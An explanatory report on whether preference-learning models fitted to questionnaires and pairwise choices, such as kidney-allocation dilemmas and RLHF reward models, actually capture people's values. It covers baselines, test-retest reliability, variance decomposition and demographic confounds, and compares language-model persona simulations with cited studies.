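# Inferring values from human choice data: identifiability and confounds in preference learning

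## How answers to questions become claims about values

Preference learning fits a model of what people want to their choices, comparisons or ratings. Economists have long used it to forecast what people will buy, and AI companies now use it to train chatbots. A model can predict a person's choices well for reasons that have little to do with what the person cares about. This matters a great deal when someone reads the model as a description of the person's values, but hardly at all when they only want a forecast.

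A value is a lasting concern that guides a person's choices across situations and that the person would stand by. A preference is one person's ranking of particular options at one time. Wanting the younger of two patients to get a kidney is a preference, which may or may not express a value such as concern for the years a patient still has to live.

### A questionnaire and a kidney

Suppose a few hundred people fill in a moral questionnaire and then repeatedly choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into categories, learns to predict each person's choices from their questionnaire answers and descriptions of the patients. It is right most of the time on pairs outside its training data. Can its builders now say what these people value?

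The study is imaginary, but both halves of it exist. The questionnaire is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and colleagues introduced in 2011 to measure five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. It has 30 items, six for each concern. *MoralBench* (2024) describes the format: respondents first rate how relevant various considerations are to their moral judgments, from 0 to 5, and then rate how far they agree with a set of moral statements. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) reprints the wording. The considerations include "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" and whether someone was good at math, which is there to catch people who are not reading. The score for each concern is the sum of its six answers.

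Among the 1,282 Norwegian respondents in *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), care and fairness scores correlate at 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall together perfectly. So a classifier that seems to depend on how much people value care may depend partly on how much they value fairness.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. In their first study, each patient was described by four facts: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children, the number of daily drinks before diagnosis, and the number of serious past crimes. Researchers call this format pairwise comparison, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes it as a popular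 way to collect moral preferences for use in AI. The Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare, also uses it.

Much of moral psychology relies on sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which harming one person would save several others and the respondent decides whether the harm is acceptable. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, researchers routinely treat a person's answers in favour of the sacrifice as a measure of how utilitarian that person is, meaning how far they judge acts by their outcomes.

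### From a concern to a claim

Suppose a study participant, Maria, really cares about people with children to raise. That value informs her judgment on the day, which she expresses by answering a question worded in a particular way. Researchers add her answer to a dataset, fit a model to the data, and publish a claim about the value based on the model. At each step, something other than the value can influence the result.

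Maria has to weigh her concern against everything else on the screen, and what weighs most may depend on her mood or on something she read at breakfast. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often construct a preference at the moment someone asks for it, out of whichever considerations happen to be salient. Other respondents hold no opinion on the matter and answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. Asking the same question again would help to expose both, but most surveys ask only once. (When Boerstler and colleagues asked up to ten times over two weeks, people changed their answers on contested pairs roughly 10 to 18% of the time.)

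The way a question is asked can also change the answer. People choose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than when they read about a 10% mortality rate, although the two phrases carry the same information. A pattern that comes from how the question was asked, rather than from what the respondent values, is an artefact. The answer format can produce artefacts as easily as the wording can. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports that human respondents who could choose a coin flip between two patients did so across the various pairs. Without that option, the same hesitation would be recorded as a preference for one patient.

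A dataset can only record the features its designers included in the question. Boerstler and colleagues listed drinking and crime in their first study, then dropped both in their second and added time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. If Maria cares most about who has waited longest, the first study can't record that concern, and any model of her choices will attribute it to other features or treat it as noise. Who stays in the data also matters. Of the 82 people who joined the second study, 52 answered enough questions to be counted.

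Fitting a model adds further assumptions. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) used Moral Machine data with only eight choices per person. They assumed that each person's moral weights vary around a group average, and they estimated the average and the individual weights together. This is a sensible way to learn from so few choices, but where Maria's own choices provide little evidence, her estimated weights depend more on what other people chose.

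The last step is to name the result. Purcell and Bonnefon (2023), in *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, used 131,015 people's answers to 30 moral questions to sort them into 16 "moral profiles", according to whether each person scored above or below the median on care, fairness, loyalty and authority. "High on care" in this scheme means scoring higher than half of the participants, so the same answers could be labeled high in one sample and low in another.

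The names given to answers can also mislead readers about the reasons behind them. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, objects to calling ordinary people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas "utilitarian" because, he argues, they lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook and commonsense moral notions explain them better. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* lists possible influences on such answers, including emotional reactions to harm, a leaning towards inaction and the wish to make a good impression. A researcher who records an answer as "utilitarian" has picked one of several explanations that fit it.

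*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes the real system most similar to the imaginary classifier. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them, and a second model uses the description to predict that person's other ratings. In the four large datasets, the best descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information that the second model could get from the ratings themselves. This is good evidence that people's answers have a personal pattern that can be described in a paragraph. Whether the pattern is a value also depends on whether the person would endorse the description, which predictive information does not measure.

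### Four ways to be right about Maria

The classifier predicts that Maria will choose the patient with two children, and she does. At least four explanations fit.

- Maria has a lasting concern for people whom others depend on. It raised her care score and it decided her choice.
- Maria belongs to a group whose members tend to give both answers, and her questionnaire works as a roundabout record of her age, sex, religion or politics.
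- Nearly everyone chooses that patient, so the prediction would have been right whatever she had written in the questionnaire.
- Something about the wording or the occasion moved both answers in the same direction. She may have wanted to come across as kind, and a high care score and a vote for the parent both serve that end.

Group membership in the second case and the wish to seem kind in the last are confounds. A confound affects both the predictor and the choice, or is correlated with the value, so it can produce the same prediction as the value would. *Effects of perspective switching and utilitarian thinking on moral judgments* cites findings that men accept sacrificial harm more often than women, and that older adults reject it more often than younger ones. Any questionnaire item that men and women answer differently would therefore help predict dilemma answers, even if it had nothing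 to do with sacrifice.

All four explanations can hold at once, for different people or for the same person. People often acquire values by growing up in a group, so Maria's concern for parents may be typical of her church and still be fully hers. Kim and colleagues found some evidence that personal and shared information both help predict choices. Their model, with personal weights spread around a common average, predicted unseen choices better than either a version with one set of weights for everybody or a version that treated each person in isolation. But they treated all the respondents as one group, so "shared" here means typical of the sample, and the comparison cannot distinguish a culture's norm from something almost anyone would say.

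Maria also can't simply report which part is distinctively hers, because people think their morals are rarer than they really are. Purcell and Bonnefon showed participants an unlabeled chart of how common the 16 moral profiles are and asked them to guess which bar was their own. In the first version of the study, 88% picked a bar for a rarer profile than their own.

Accuracy does not help to choose among the four explanations, because it measures only how often predictions match answers, and all four produce matches. In the kidney data, about 17% of human answers went against the majority on the 14 pairs that Dickerson and colleagues used for one comparison. A program that knew nothing about the respondents and always chose the majority's patient would therefore be right about 83% of the time on those pairs. In the same paper, two kinds of small model that learned from each person's own earlier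 choices reached 77% and 82% accuracy. These models were tested on different pairs, with randomly generated patients, so the figures do not show that knowing the person is useless. But 82% accuracy means very little unless it is compared with the accuracy of always guessing the majority's answer on the same questions.

Whether more data would help depends on identifiability, that is, on whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer. If a stable value and a group habit lead to the same answers on a form, collecting more of the same forms cannot distinguish them. Other kinds of data can help. Ghafouri and colleagues list some marks of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives a change to an equivalent wording, predicts what the person does and fits with related attitudes. These marks can still mislead, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative",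 when the researcher meant "supportive", will give consistent answers to a different question from the one the researcher intended.

### The choice rule

Most of the models in this field connect wants to choices through a number called utility. Utility is the number a choice model gives an option so that options with higher numbers are chosen more often. The usual link between the two is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model. For options A and B with utilities uA and uB,

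P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB))).

The probability that a person chooses A depends only on the difference between the two options' utilities. It is one half when the utilities are equal. As A's utility rises further above the other option's, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, which allows for indecision and mistakes.

Boerstler and colleagues used this rule for each participant, with utility as a weighted sum of the patient's features. Suppose the weights are 1 for each decade of life gained, 0.5 for each child and −0.25 for each daily drink. Patient A would gain two decades, has one child and used to have two drinks a day, so uA = 2 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Patient B would gain one decade and has no children and no drinking history, so uB = 1. The difference is 1, so the rule predicts that a person with these weights will choose A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about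 0.73.

The questionnaire can enter the model through the weights. Suppose each point of care score above the average adds 0.1 to the weight on a child. Maria scores five points above average, so a child counts 1 for her instead of 0.5. The utility of A rises to 2.5, the difference to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82. But the model already predicted A without the questionnaire, and it would still predict A for everyone except people more than ten points below the average, on a scale that spans thirty points. On this pair the questionnaire changes the model's confidence but almost never its prediction, so the number of correct predictions would be almost the same whether or not Maria's care score had anything to do with her choice. Interpreting the fitted weights is a further problem, since different sets of utilities can imply exactly the same choices.

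### The same rule in AI training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make chatbots give answers that people like, uses the same formula. Annotators see two answers to one prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, adjusting it to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible under the logistic rule. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the derivation. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score high. In the terms of *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the logistic rule is a binary logit, a model economists know well, and pooling many annotators does not recover a neutral "human preference", because the score also depends on whose comparisons were used and how the fitting combined them. *From Approximation to Emergence*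 (2026) likewise calls the reward model a proxy and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute utility. Both the kidney classifier and the reward model are thus used to infer what people want from numbers fitted to their choices.

A forecaster can be right about Maria's answers for any of the four reasons without doing harm, as long as future questions resemble today's. A system that acts for her has to identify which reason it was. If it has learned her group's habits, it will overrule her when she disagrees with her group, possibly on the decisions she cares about most. If it has learned how a certain wording affects her answers, its decisions will change with the wording. A forecast that changes in this way is accurate, but a hospital system that does so will give the kidney to a different patient because someone reworded the form.

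## What a predictor's accuracy is made of

Before asking which of the four explanations holds for Maria, we need to know how much of a forecast's accuracy comes from information about her. Often very little of it does. On one set of paired kidney patients, always guessing the patient most people chose was right about 83% of the time, and guessing the majority's answer also does well on many other questions.

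### Seventy percent without knowing anyone

Suppose researchers put five yes-or-no dilemmas to a large group, and the share of people who choose the more popular answer is 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, respectively. The majority baseline predicts that everyone will choose the more popular answer to each dilemma. It is correct for 90% of people on the first dilemma, 80% on the second and so on, so its overall accuracy is (90 + 80 + 70 + 60 + 50) / 5 = 70%.

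A few weeks later the researchers ask the same people the same questions, and people repeat their own answers 85% of the time. Many studies judge models against this figure, called test-retest reliability, on the reasoning that a model shouldn't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. By that standard the majority baseline scores 70 / 85, or 82%. A paper could truthfully report that its predictor reproduces people's answers 82% as well as they do themselves, even though the predictor gives everyone the same five answers.

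If people chose at random, with probabilities matching the group's split, they would repeat their own answers 82, 68, 58, 52 and 50% of the time on the five dilemmas, or 62% on average. They actually do so 85% of the time, so there must be lasting differences between them. The majority baseline misses all of these differences, which leaves a better predictor plenty of room to improve on it.

Self-consistency is not a true ceiling either. Suppose a dilemma splits a group 90 to 10 because everyone answers at random with those odds. They will give the same answer on a retest 82% of the time, but the majority baseline will be right 90% of the time, or 110% of self-consistency. The baseline does better because a retest compares two noisy answers, whereas a predictor can give the person's usual answer every time. In the five-dilemma example, if everyone has a usual answer and gives it with the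 same probability q, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.85 and q is about 0.92, so a perfect model of these people would score about 92%.

It is more informative to measure how much of the gap between the baseline and self-consistency a model closes than to divide its accuracy by self-consistency. In this example, guessing the majority choice is 70% accurate, and people repeat their earlier choices 85% of the time on a retest. A model with 74% accuracy reaches 87% of self-consistency but closes only 4 points of the 15-point gap.

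### Splitting an answer into four parts

On a rating scale, the average answer to a question takes the place of the majority's answer. Researchers call it the item mean. Suppose Maria rates from 0 to 100 how far she agrees that parents should come first for transplants, and she answers 84. The item mean is 60. Over the whole survey she tends to answer 5 points higher than other people. On this question she is reliably another 15 points higher, and the remaining 4 points come from the day she happened to answer. So 84 = 60 + 5 + 15 + 4. In general, for person p, question i and occasion t:

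answer(p, i, t) = item mean(i) + person signal(p) + person-by-item signal(p, i) + noise(p, i, t).

The person signal is someone's lasting tendency to answer higher or lower than others on all questions. The person-by-item signal is the lasting part of their answer to one question that neither the item mean nor that general tendency explains. Noise is whatever changes from one occasion to the next. If Maria has a special concern for parents, it is part of the 15 points, but her group's habits or a consistent reaction to the wording could also contribute to them. The 5 points may only mean that she tends to use the upper end of scales.

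A model that predicts 60 for everyone misses Maria's answer by 24 points. Under a common scoring rule, 100 minus the size of the error, it still gets 76 out of 100. To find out whether a model distinguishes Maria from other people, researchers have to set the item mean aside and look at her deviation from it, the last three terms of the formula. If those three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add up:

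variance of deviations = V(person) + V(person-by-item) + V(noise).

A survey given only once cannot identify the last two shares separately. Maria's lasting view on one question and a slip of her finger each appear once, in the same cell of the data, so recruiting more people or adding more questions does not separate them.

Repeated answers make it possible to separate these shares using generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics that measures how much each source of variation contributes to a score. The first step is to multiply each person's deviation on a question by their deviation on the same question at the second occasion, then average the products. Noise on the two occasions is unrelated and averages out, which leaves V(person) + V(person-by-item). Repeating the calculation with two different questions, one from each occasion, gives V(person), because the answers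 then share only the person's general tendency. Subtracting V(person) from the first average gives V(person-by-item), and subtracting the first average from the total variance gives the noise variance.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this theory to Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. The participants answered some of the questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. On the 49 repeated questions with suitable scales, the variance of deviations came to about 677 squared points. The fitted model puts the part common to both answers to a question at about 414, and the part common to a person's answers to different questions at about 43. So the person-by-item variance is 414 − 43 = 371, and the noise is 677 − 414 = 263. (The authors estimated all the parts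 together by restricted maximum likelihood, a method that copes with people who did not answer every question, but the logic is the same.)

Stable differences account for 61.2% of the variance in deviations, and noise accounts for the other 38.8%. The stable part consists of 54.8 points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 points of person signal. Most of the stable variation in people's answers is therefore specific to the question. A general description of someone as generous, cautious or agreeable won't capture it unless the description bears on that question.

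### How much of this language models recover

Ahn and colleagues studied what large language models pick up when researchers use them as stand-ins for real people. In such studies, a model reads a persona, which describes one participant using demographics or earlier survey answers, and predicts how that participant will answer something else. They rescored the stand-ins' predictions from four earlier projects, which covered Twin-2K-500; the Megastudy, a set of new studies with people from the Twin-2K-500 pool; SocSci210, a collection of 210 social science experiments; and the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES), a political survey. They compared these predictions with an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer from the average of other participants' answers to the same question and uses no information about that person.

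| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline's accuracy | Share of deviation variance the model explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.65 | 75.56 | 5.28% |
| Megastudy, GPT-4.1 | 75.80 | 76.91 | 4.44% |
| SocSci210, a fine-tuned Qwen model | 71.36 | 73.30 | 1.83% |
| ANES, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.77% |

Accuracy runs from 0 to 100. The scoring rules differ between datasets, so only figures within a row are comparable. The baseline beats the language model in every row. In Twin-2K-500, people scored 81.63 at reproducing their own answers. The language model reaches 89.0% of that score, while the item mean reaches 92.6%.

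The baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which the language model doesn't have. That is a fair objection to the comparison when the purpose is to forecast a question that nobody has answered yet. No item mean exists then, so a model's estimate of it is useful. In the Megastudy, the models' average predictions correlated at 0.774 with the human averages. But a researcher who claims to have predicted individuals needs accuracy beyond what the item mean provides, however the model estimated the typical answer.

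The last column measures that directly. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the human item mean from both the answers and the predictions, then squared the correlation between the remainders. A model that predicts the item mean for everyone leaves no variation to correlate. Since noise is unpredictable, even a perfect model could not exceed the stable share, which is 61.2% in Twin-2K-500. The language model's 5.28% is about 9% of that limit.

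These figures are small, but they are not due to chance. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the Megastudy predictions so that each participant got one meant for someone else in the same study. Over 10,000 reassignments, the explained share never rose above 0.036%, compared with 4.44% under the correct pairing, so the personas do carry some information about the individuals they represent. The same shuffle shows why group-level success is no evidence of accuracy about individuals. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out that predictions could match the human distribution and the effect of an experimental treatment, and would still match both if they were assigned to the wrong people. Conversely, predictions that are all 20 points too high have poor accuracy but may still rank people perfectly, and a small sample of real answers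 would be enough to correct the shift.

Of the person signal in Twin-2K-500, the language model recovered about a third. Of the much larger person-by-item signal it recovered about a tenth. For comparison, a participant's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal. It did not recover everything because the earlier answer contains noise of its own. (The two answers correlate at 0.612, so one accounts for about 37% of the variance in the other.)

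The average hides large differences between questions. The recovered person-by-item signal was 13.4 points of variance on ten questions about the participant's own support for various policies, but only 0.4 points on the 29 questions outside the policy task, although people's answers to those questions had nearly as much stable signal. In the election survey, almost everything the model recovered came from party identification and ideology, and almost nothing from patriotism. This pattern would be expected if a persona helps only where it contains something related to the question, but it could also occur if the model fails to use relevant information.

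Ahn and colleagues trained a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights to reduce overfitting, for each question on the records behind the personas and tested it on people outside its training data. It explained 15.35% of the variance in deviations in Twin-2K-500 and 9.00% in the Megastudy, two to three times what the language model explained. The records therefore contain more information about individuals than the language model extracted. Unlike the language model, however, the regression could learn from other participants' answers how the records relate to each question. The classifier in the kidney example could do the same, so the regression is the better guide to how well a questionnaire could work there. Even so, the 15.35% it explained is only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500.

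Training a language model on people's real answers, known as fine-tuning, reduced the recovered person-by-item signal in both comparisons that Ahn and colleagues could make. The signal fell from 4.31 points of variance to 1.71 in the Megastudy model and from 5.67 to 0.52 in the Twin-2K-500 model. The spread of the Megastudy model's predictions rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model became worse at predicting which person would give which answer, and its average answers drifted further from the human averages. These were only two attempts, one of them a light one on 500 personas. Better training might do better, but SocSci210 gives a reason for caution. One version of its fine-tuned model explained 7.57% of the variance in deviations on the studies it had trained on but 0.73% on new ones, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini with no such training explained 1.77%.

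None of this proves that language models cannot predict individuals. The newest models in the comparison, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, and very few of the questions were moral dilemmas. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, report a more encouraging result from Germany. They built stand-ins for 500 members of a long-running household panel and tested them on 183 held-out questions. Within each question, the best stand-ins' answers correlated with people's real answers at 0.590 on average. They give the corresponding figure for the Megastudy as 0.197. The panel recorded more than 900 answers per person in a single year and covers employment, family and household equipment as well as opinions, so some of the success may come from inferring people's circumstances from related facts. When the models reasoned explicitly before answering, the correlation rose but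 accuracy did not change, which shows that individual prediction can improve without a gain in accuracy.

### Agents that match people 85% as well as they match themselves

The best-known claim to simulate individuals rests on the ratio from the five-dilemma example. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their life stories and views on society. They created an agent for each participant by putting the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and telling the model to imitate that person. Each agent then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard American survey of backgrounds, behaviour and attitudes. The agents' answers matched the participants' 68.85% of the time. Participants who took the survey again two weeks later matched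 their own first answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the headline figure, 0.85.

Dividing by self-consistency keeps a model from losing credit on questions that people themselves answer differently two weeks later. But the model still gets credit for knowing what Americans usually say. The questions had 3.7 options on average, so random guessing would have been right 27% of the time, and the gap between 27% and 69% makes the agents look very well informed. To interpret that gap, one needs to know how much of it would be closed by always giving the most common answer to each question, but the 2024 paper has no such baseline.

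Park and colleagues' study does have a partial substitute in the agents built from a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology alone, which reached 0.71. Both kinds of agent draw on the same model's general knowledge of Americans, so the 14 points between 0.71 and 0.85 must come from the interview. That is a substantial gain, nearly half of the distance from the demographic agents to full self-consistency. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a 2026 version of the work in which interview agents reach 0.83 and demographic agents 0.74, which reduces the gain to about a third of that distance.

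It is harder to say what the gain consists of. The survey asks about people's backgrounds as well as their attitudes, and a life-story interview will already have revealed some of the background answers. The interview also touched on several of the survey's topics, including race and policing, so agents could sometimes repeat a stated opinion. That is a legitimate way to recover person-by-item signal, and it fits what Ahn and colleagues found on the policy questions, but it is very different from inferring a value and applying it to an unfamiliar case. On five economic games with real money at stake, where the interview contained nothing so directly relevant, agents with interviews did not make significantly smaller errors than agents without them. Giving each agent somebody else's interview would be a simple way to test how much of the survey result is personal, because any accuracy that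 remained could not depend on information specific to the individual.

### One small model per person

A study by Clearer Thinking, which builds free online tools for self-reflection, seems to escape these problems because it fits a separate model to each participant. In *Research Report*, Over and Greenberg asked 359 Americans to rate the immorality of various actions from 0 to 5. Each person rated around 130 of 323 short scenarios. Two language models had scored every scenario on 38 moral principles, such as dishonesty or abuse of power, and a human had settled their disagreements. A linear regression for each participant then found the weights on these principles that best reproduced that person's ratings. Over and Greenberg did not allow negative weights because, they argued, real people do not think an action is better for causing more suffering. They later cut the list to 15 principles.

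On ratings held back from each person for testing, the models had a reported median R² of 0.47 and a mean of 0.38. R² here is the share of the variation in one person's ratings, from scenario to scenario, that a model accounts for. Predicting the person's own average rating every time would give an R² of zero. That is a very weak baseline, since it predicts that the person will rate a white lie and a drugging as equally bad.

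The scenarios vary widely in how bad nearly everyone finds them. A grandparent who tells a gap-toothed child that she has the most beautiful smile gets an average rating near 0, while a scammer who steals an elderly person's life savings gets one near 5. Any model that ranks the scenarios by how bad they are will therefore predict most participants' ratings fairly well. The scores on the 15 principles already contain much of that ranking, because the language models rated how seriously each action violated each principle. Since the weights can't be negative, even another person's weights would tend to rate the scammer as worse than the grandparent.

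The figure of 0.47 should be compared with the figure obtained by using other participants' average rating of each scenario as the prediction. The personal weights have added a little if that average alone reaches 0.40, and nothing if it reaches 0.50. A second comparison is with a regression that uses one set of weights for all participants, the kind of comparison Kim and colleagues made with the Moral Machine data. Over and Greenberg give neither figure. They also don't report a retest, so we don't know how much of the remaining variation is noise.

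The weights do seem to capture something personal. In one scenario, a man's dog is killed by a car and he cooks and eats it. Of the 118 people who rated this, 26% gave the highest possible score and 8% the lowest, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's rating. The 45 raters with positive weights on both impurity and social taboos gave it 4.2 on average, while the 15 with zero weight on both gave it 1.5, a large difference in the expected direction. Some of this difference is circular if a person's rating of this scenario helped to set their weights, and 15 people is a small group. Still, a personal model could be useful for contested cases like this one.

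The data don't support reading the weights as a list of what someone values. Over and Greenberg point out that a person may still care about a principle with zero weight, to a degree that related principles already explain. They dropped physical pain from their principles because it improved the predictions for very few people once the others were in the model. Presumably most participants do object to hurting people, and the overlapping principles had already accounted for that objection.

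### What a claim about individuals has to report

Ahn and colleagues found that six of 52 empirical papers favouring the use of language models in place of human respondents compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers, though anyone who has the answers can easily compute the item mean.

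A study that claims to predict individuals should report a baseline that predicts each person's answer from the average of everyone else's answers to that question, using the same people and questions as the model. For choices between two options, the baseline can be the majority's answer. The study should also report a score that the question's average does not affect, such as the correlation between predictions and answers across people within each question. If accuracy is high but this correlation is near zero, the model has learned how people generally answer each question, not how individuals differ. Shuffling the predictions among participants then tests whether a small correlation could be due to chance.

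Researchers must ask at least some participants the same questions again to tell whether the remaining error comes from the model. Without a retest, a correlation of 0.2 could mean that the model missed nearly all the predictable variation in the answers or that there was little to predict. The test questions should also be new to the model, as the drop from 7.57% to 0.73% in SocSci210 illustrates.

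For the kidney classifier, this would take a few additions to a study its builders have already run. They would report how often guessing the majority's choice would have been correct on the test pairs, ask perhaps a hundred participants to judge those pairs again, and count how many of the participants who went against the majority the classifier had predicted would do so. If it predicted the majority's choice for all of them, its accuracy is no evidence of what Maria values, even on the pairs where it is right about her.

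## Whether questionnaires add anything to demographics

The kidney classifier might beat the majority baseline and correctly identify many of the people who go against the majority. It could do both by inferring each respondent's sex, age, religion or politics from the questionnaire and then predicting what such people usually choose.

### How a group gets into a prediction

Maria's church taught her to put parents first, and she came to believe it, so she chooses the patient with two children. Her group influenced her choice through a value she holds.

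The groups people belong to also affect their circumstances and their beliefs about the facts. Two people choosing which patient should get a kidney may both want it to add as many years of life as possible. One comes from a town where several transplant patients went back to drinking, so she expects a heavy drinker's transplant to fail and picks the other patient. They disagree about who should get the kidney although they value the same thing.

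A model's stereotype of a group can affect its prediction independently of the person's actual values. A language model that reads "conservative, aged 62" may predict whatever its training text associates with such people, even if real conservatives of that age mostly answer otherwise. In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, told the models to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a progressive or someone very religious, and compared the results with those of real respondents. Among real people, age and gender made the most difference and political views made little. In the models, political labels produced especially large shifts. GPT-4o in the role of a progressive reversed its usual preference for saving people of higher social status, whereas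 all groups of real respondents leaned the same way as one another on each of the study's nine dimensions.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar exaggeration in newer models. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini a profile of each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, made up of the person's background and answers to a values questionnaire, and asked for that person's answers to 15 attitude questions. The profiles accounted for 19.2% of the variance in the real answers, compared with 61.7% in Gemini's answers and 46.8% in GPT-5-mini's. Real people who share a profile disagree with one another much more than the models' answers suggest.

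### Right about the group only

In a hypothetical survey, equal numbers of townspeople and villagers choose between patients A and B. Seventy percent of the townspeople choose A, and 30% of the villagers do. Half of all respondents choose A, so the majority baseline is right 50% of the time. If a questionnaire reveals only where each respondent lives, a classifier that uses it will predict A for every townsperson and B for every villager, and it will be right 70% of the time.

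This classifier makes the same prediction for all townspeople, so it is wrong about every townsperson who chooses B, and swapping predictions among townspeople changes nothing. It can still appear to distinguish between individuals, because its predictions correlate with people's choices at 0.4 and randomly reassigning those predictions among all respondents would cut its accuracy to 50%.

A different questionnaire asks about a value whose holders choose A 90% of the time, while everyone else chooses A 10% of the time. Three quarters of the townspeople hold this value, but only a quarter of the villagers do. The share of townspeople who choose A is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and the corresponding sum for villagers gives 0.30, as before. Answers to this questionnaire predict 90% of the choices correctly in both groups. Someone who sees only the 70–30 split can't tell whether a questionnaire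 measures such a value or only reveals where people live.

Many real groups differ less than these two. If 80% of townspeople and 60% of villagers chose A, the best prediction would be A for everybody, so knowing where people live would not improve accuracy.

### Accuracy beyond demographics

One test is to fit one model to demographics alone and another to demographics and the questionnaire, then compare them on people outside the training data. In the invented case, the questionnaire that only reveals where people live adds nothing to the 70% from demographics alone, while the questionnaire about the value adds 20 points.

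This comparison is necessary because digital traces can predict gender much better than they predict values. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) collected a month of web browsing or smartphone data from 7,633 Americans, who also completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Classifiers used the digital traces to predict whether each person scored above or below the median on each value. They were judged by how often they would rank a random high scorer above a random low scorer, so guessing would give 50%. The classifiers reached 58 to 67% for the moral foundations and about 60% for the Schwartz values, compared with 90% for gender.

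Data that reveal gender so well can predict a value by way of gender. If 60% of women and 40% of men scored high on care, in a sample with equal numbers of each, then knowing people's gender and nothing else would give a score of 60%. Kalimeri and colleagues report 62% for care. The 60 and 40 are invented, but they show how small a gap between groups could account for a result of this size. (Not every demographic fact was easy to predict. The classifiers reached only 59% for education and 60% for a choice among four political affiliations.)

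*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaires with demographics directly in the Megastudy, a set of 19 preregistered studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or the likelihood of applying for a job. A language model predicted each participant's answers after reading either nothing about the person, 14 demographic answers, or the person's full record of more than 500 earlier answers. The last column of the table comes from Ahn and colleagues, who later rescored the Megastudy's predictions and used the model's least random setting.

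| What the model read | Accuracy | Correlation across people | Share of deviation variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 | 0.10% |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 | 2.19% |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 | 4.44% |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Random answers would score 0.629. Adding the full record to demographics raises accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance (p = 0.37). But it raises the correlation by about a third and doubles the share of people's deviations from the item mean that the predictions explain.

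Peng and colleagues use an example of two people with similar demographics to explain the disagreement. On a seven-point scale where higher scores mean feeling less in control, one person answers 2 and the other 4. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both. A model given their full records predicts 3 for the first and 5 for the second. All four predictions are one point off, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the one with full records correctly predicts which person feels less in control.

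A little algebra shows how general the problem is. Let r be the correlation between predictions and answers on one question, and let s be the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers. If the average prediction is correct, then

mean squared error / variance of answers = 1 + s² − 2rs.

Predicting the item mean for everybody makes s zero, so the ratio is 1. In the Megastudy, r was about 0.2 and the predictions typically had 63% of the human spread. The ratio is then about 1.14 (1 + 0.63² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.63), which is worse than ignoring the differences between people. The predictions contain some information about individuals but vary far more than that information justifies. With r = 0.2, the ratio is lowest when s is also 0.2, and even then it is 0.96, which makes a typical error only about 2% smaller. Peng and colleagues measured absolute rather than squared errors, but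 the same trade-off applies. When correlations are this low, accuracy is almost no help in deciding whether a questionnaire adds anything.

The explained deviations are a better guide, and they suggest that the language model could recover about half as much from demographics alone as from the full records. This finding applies to one way of using questionnaires, though, since the regression that Ahn and colleagues trained on the same records explained about twice as much as the language model did.

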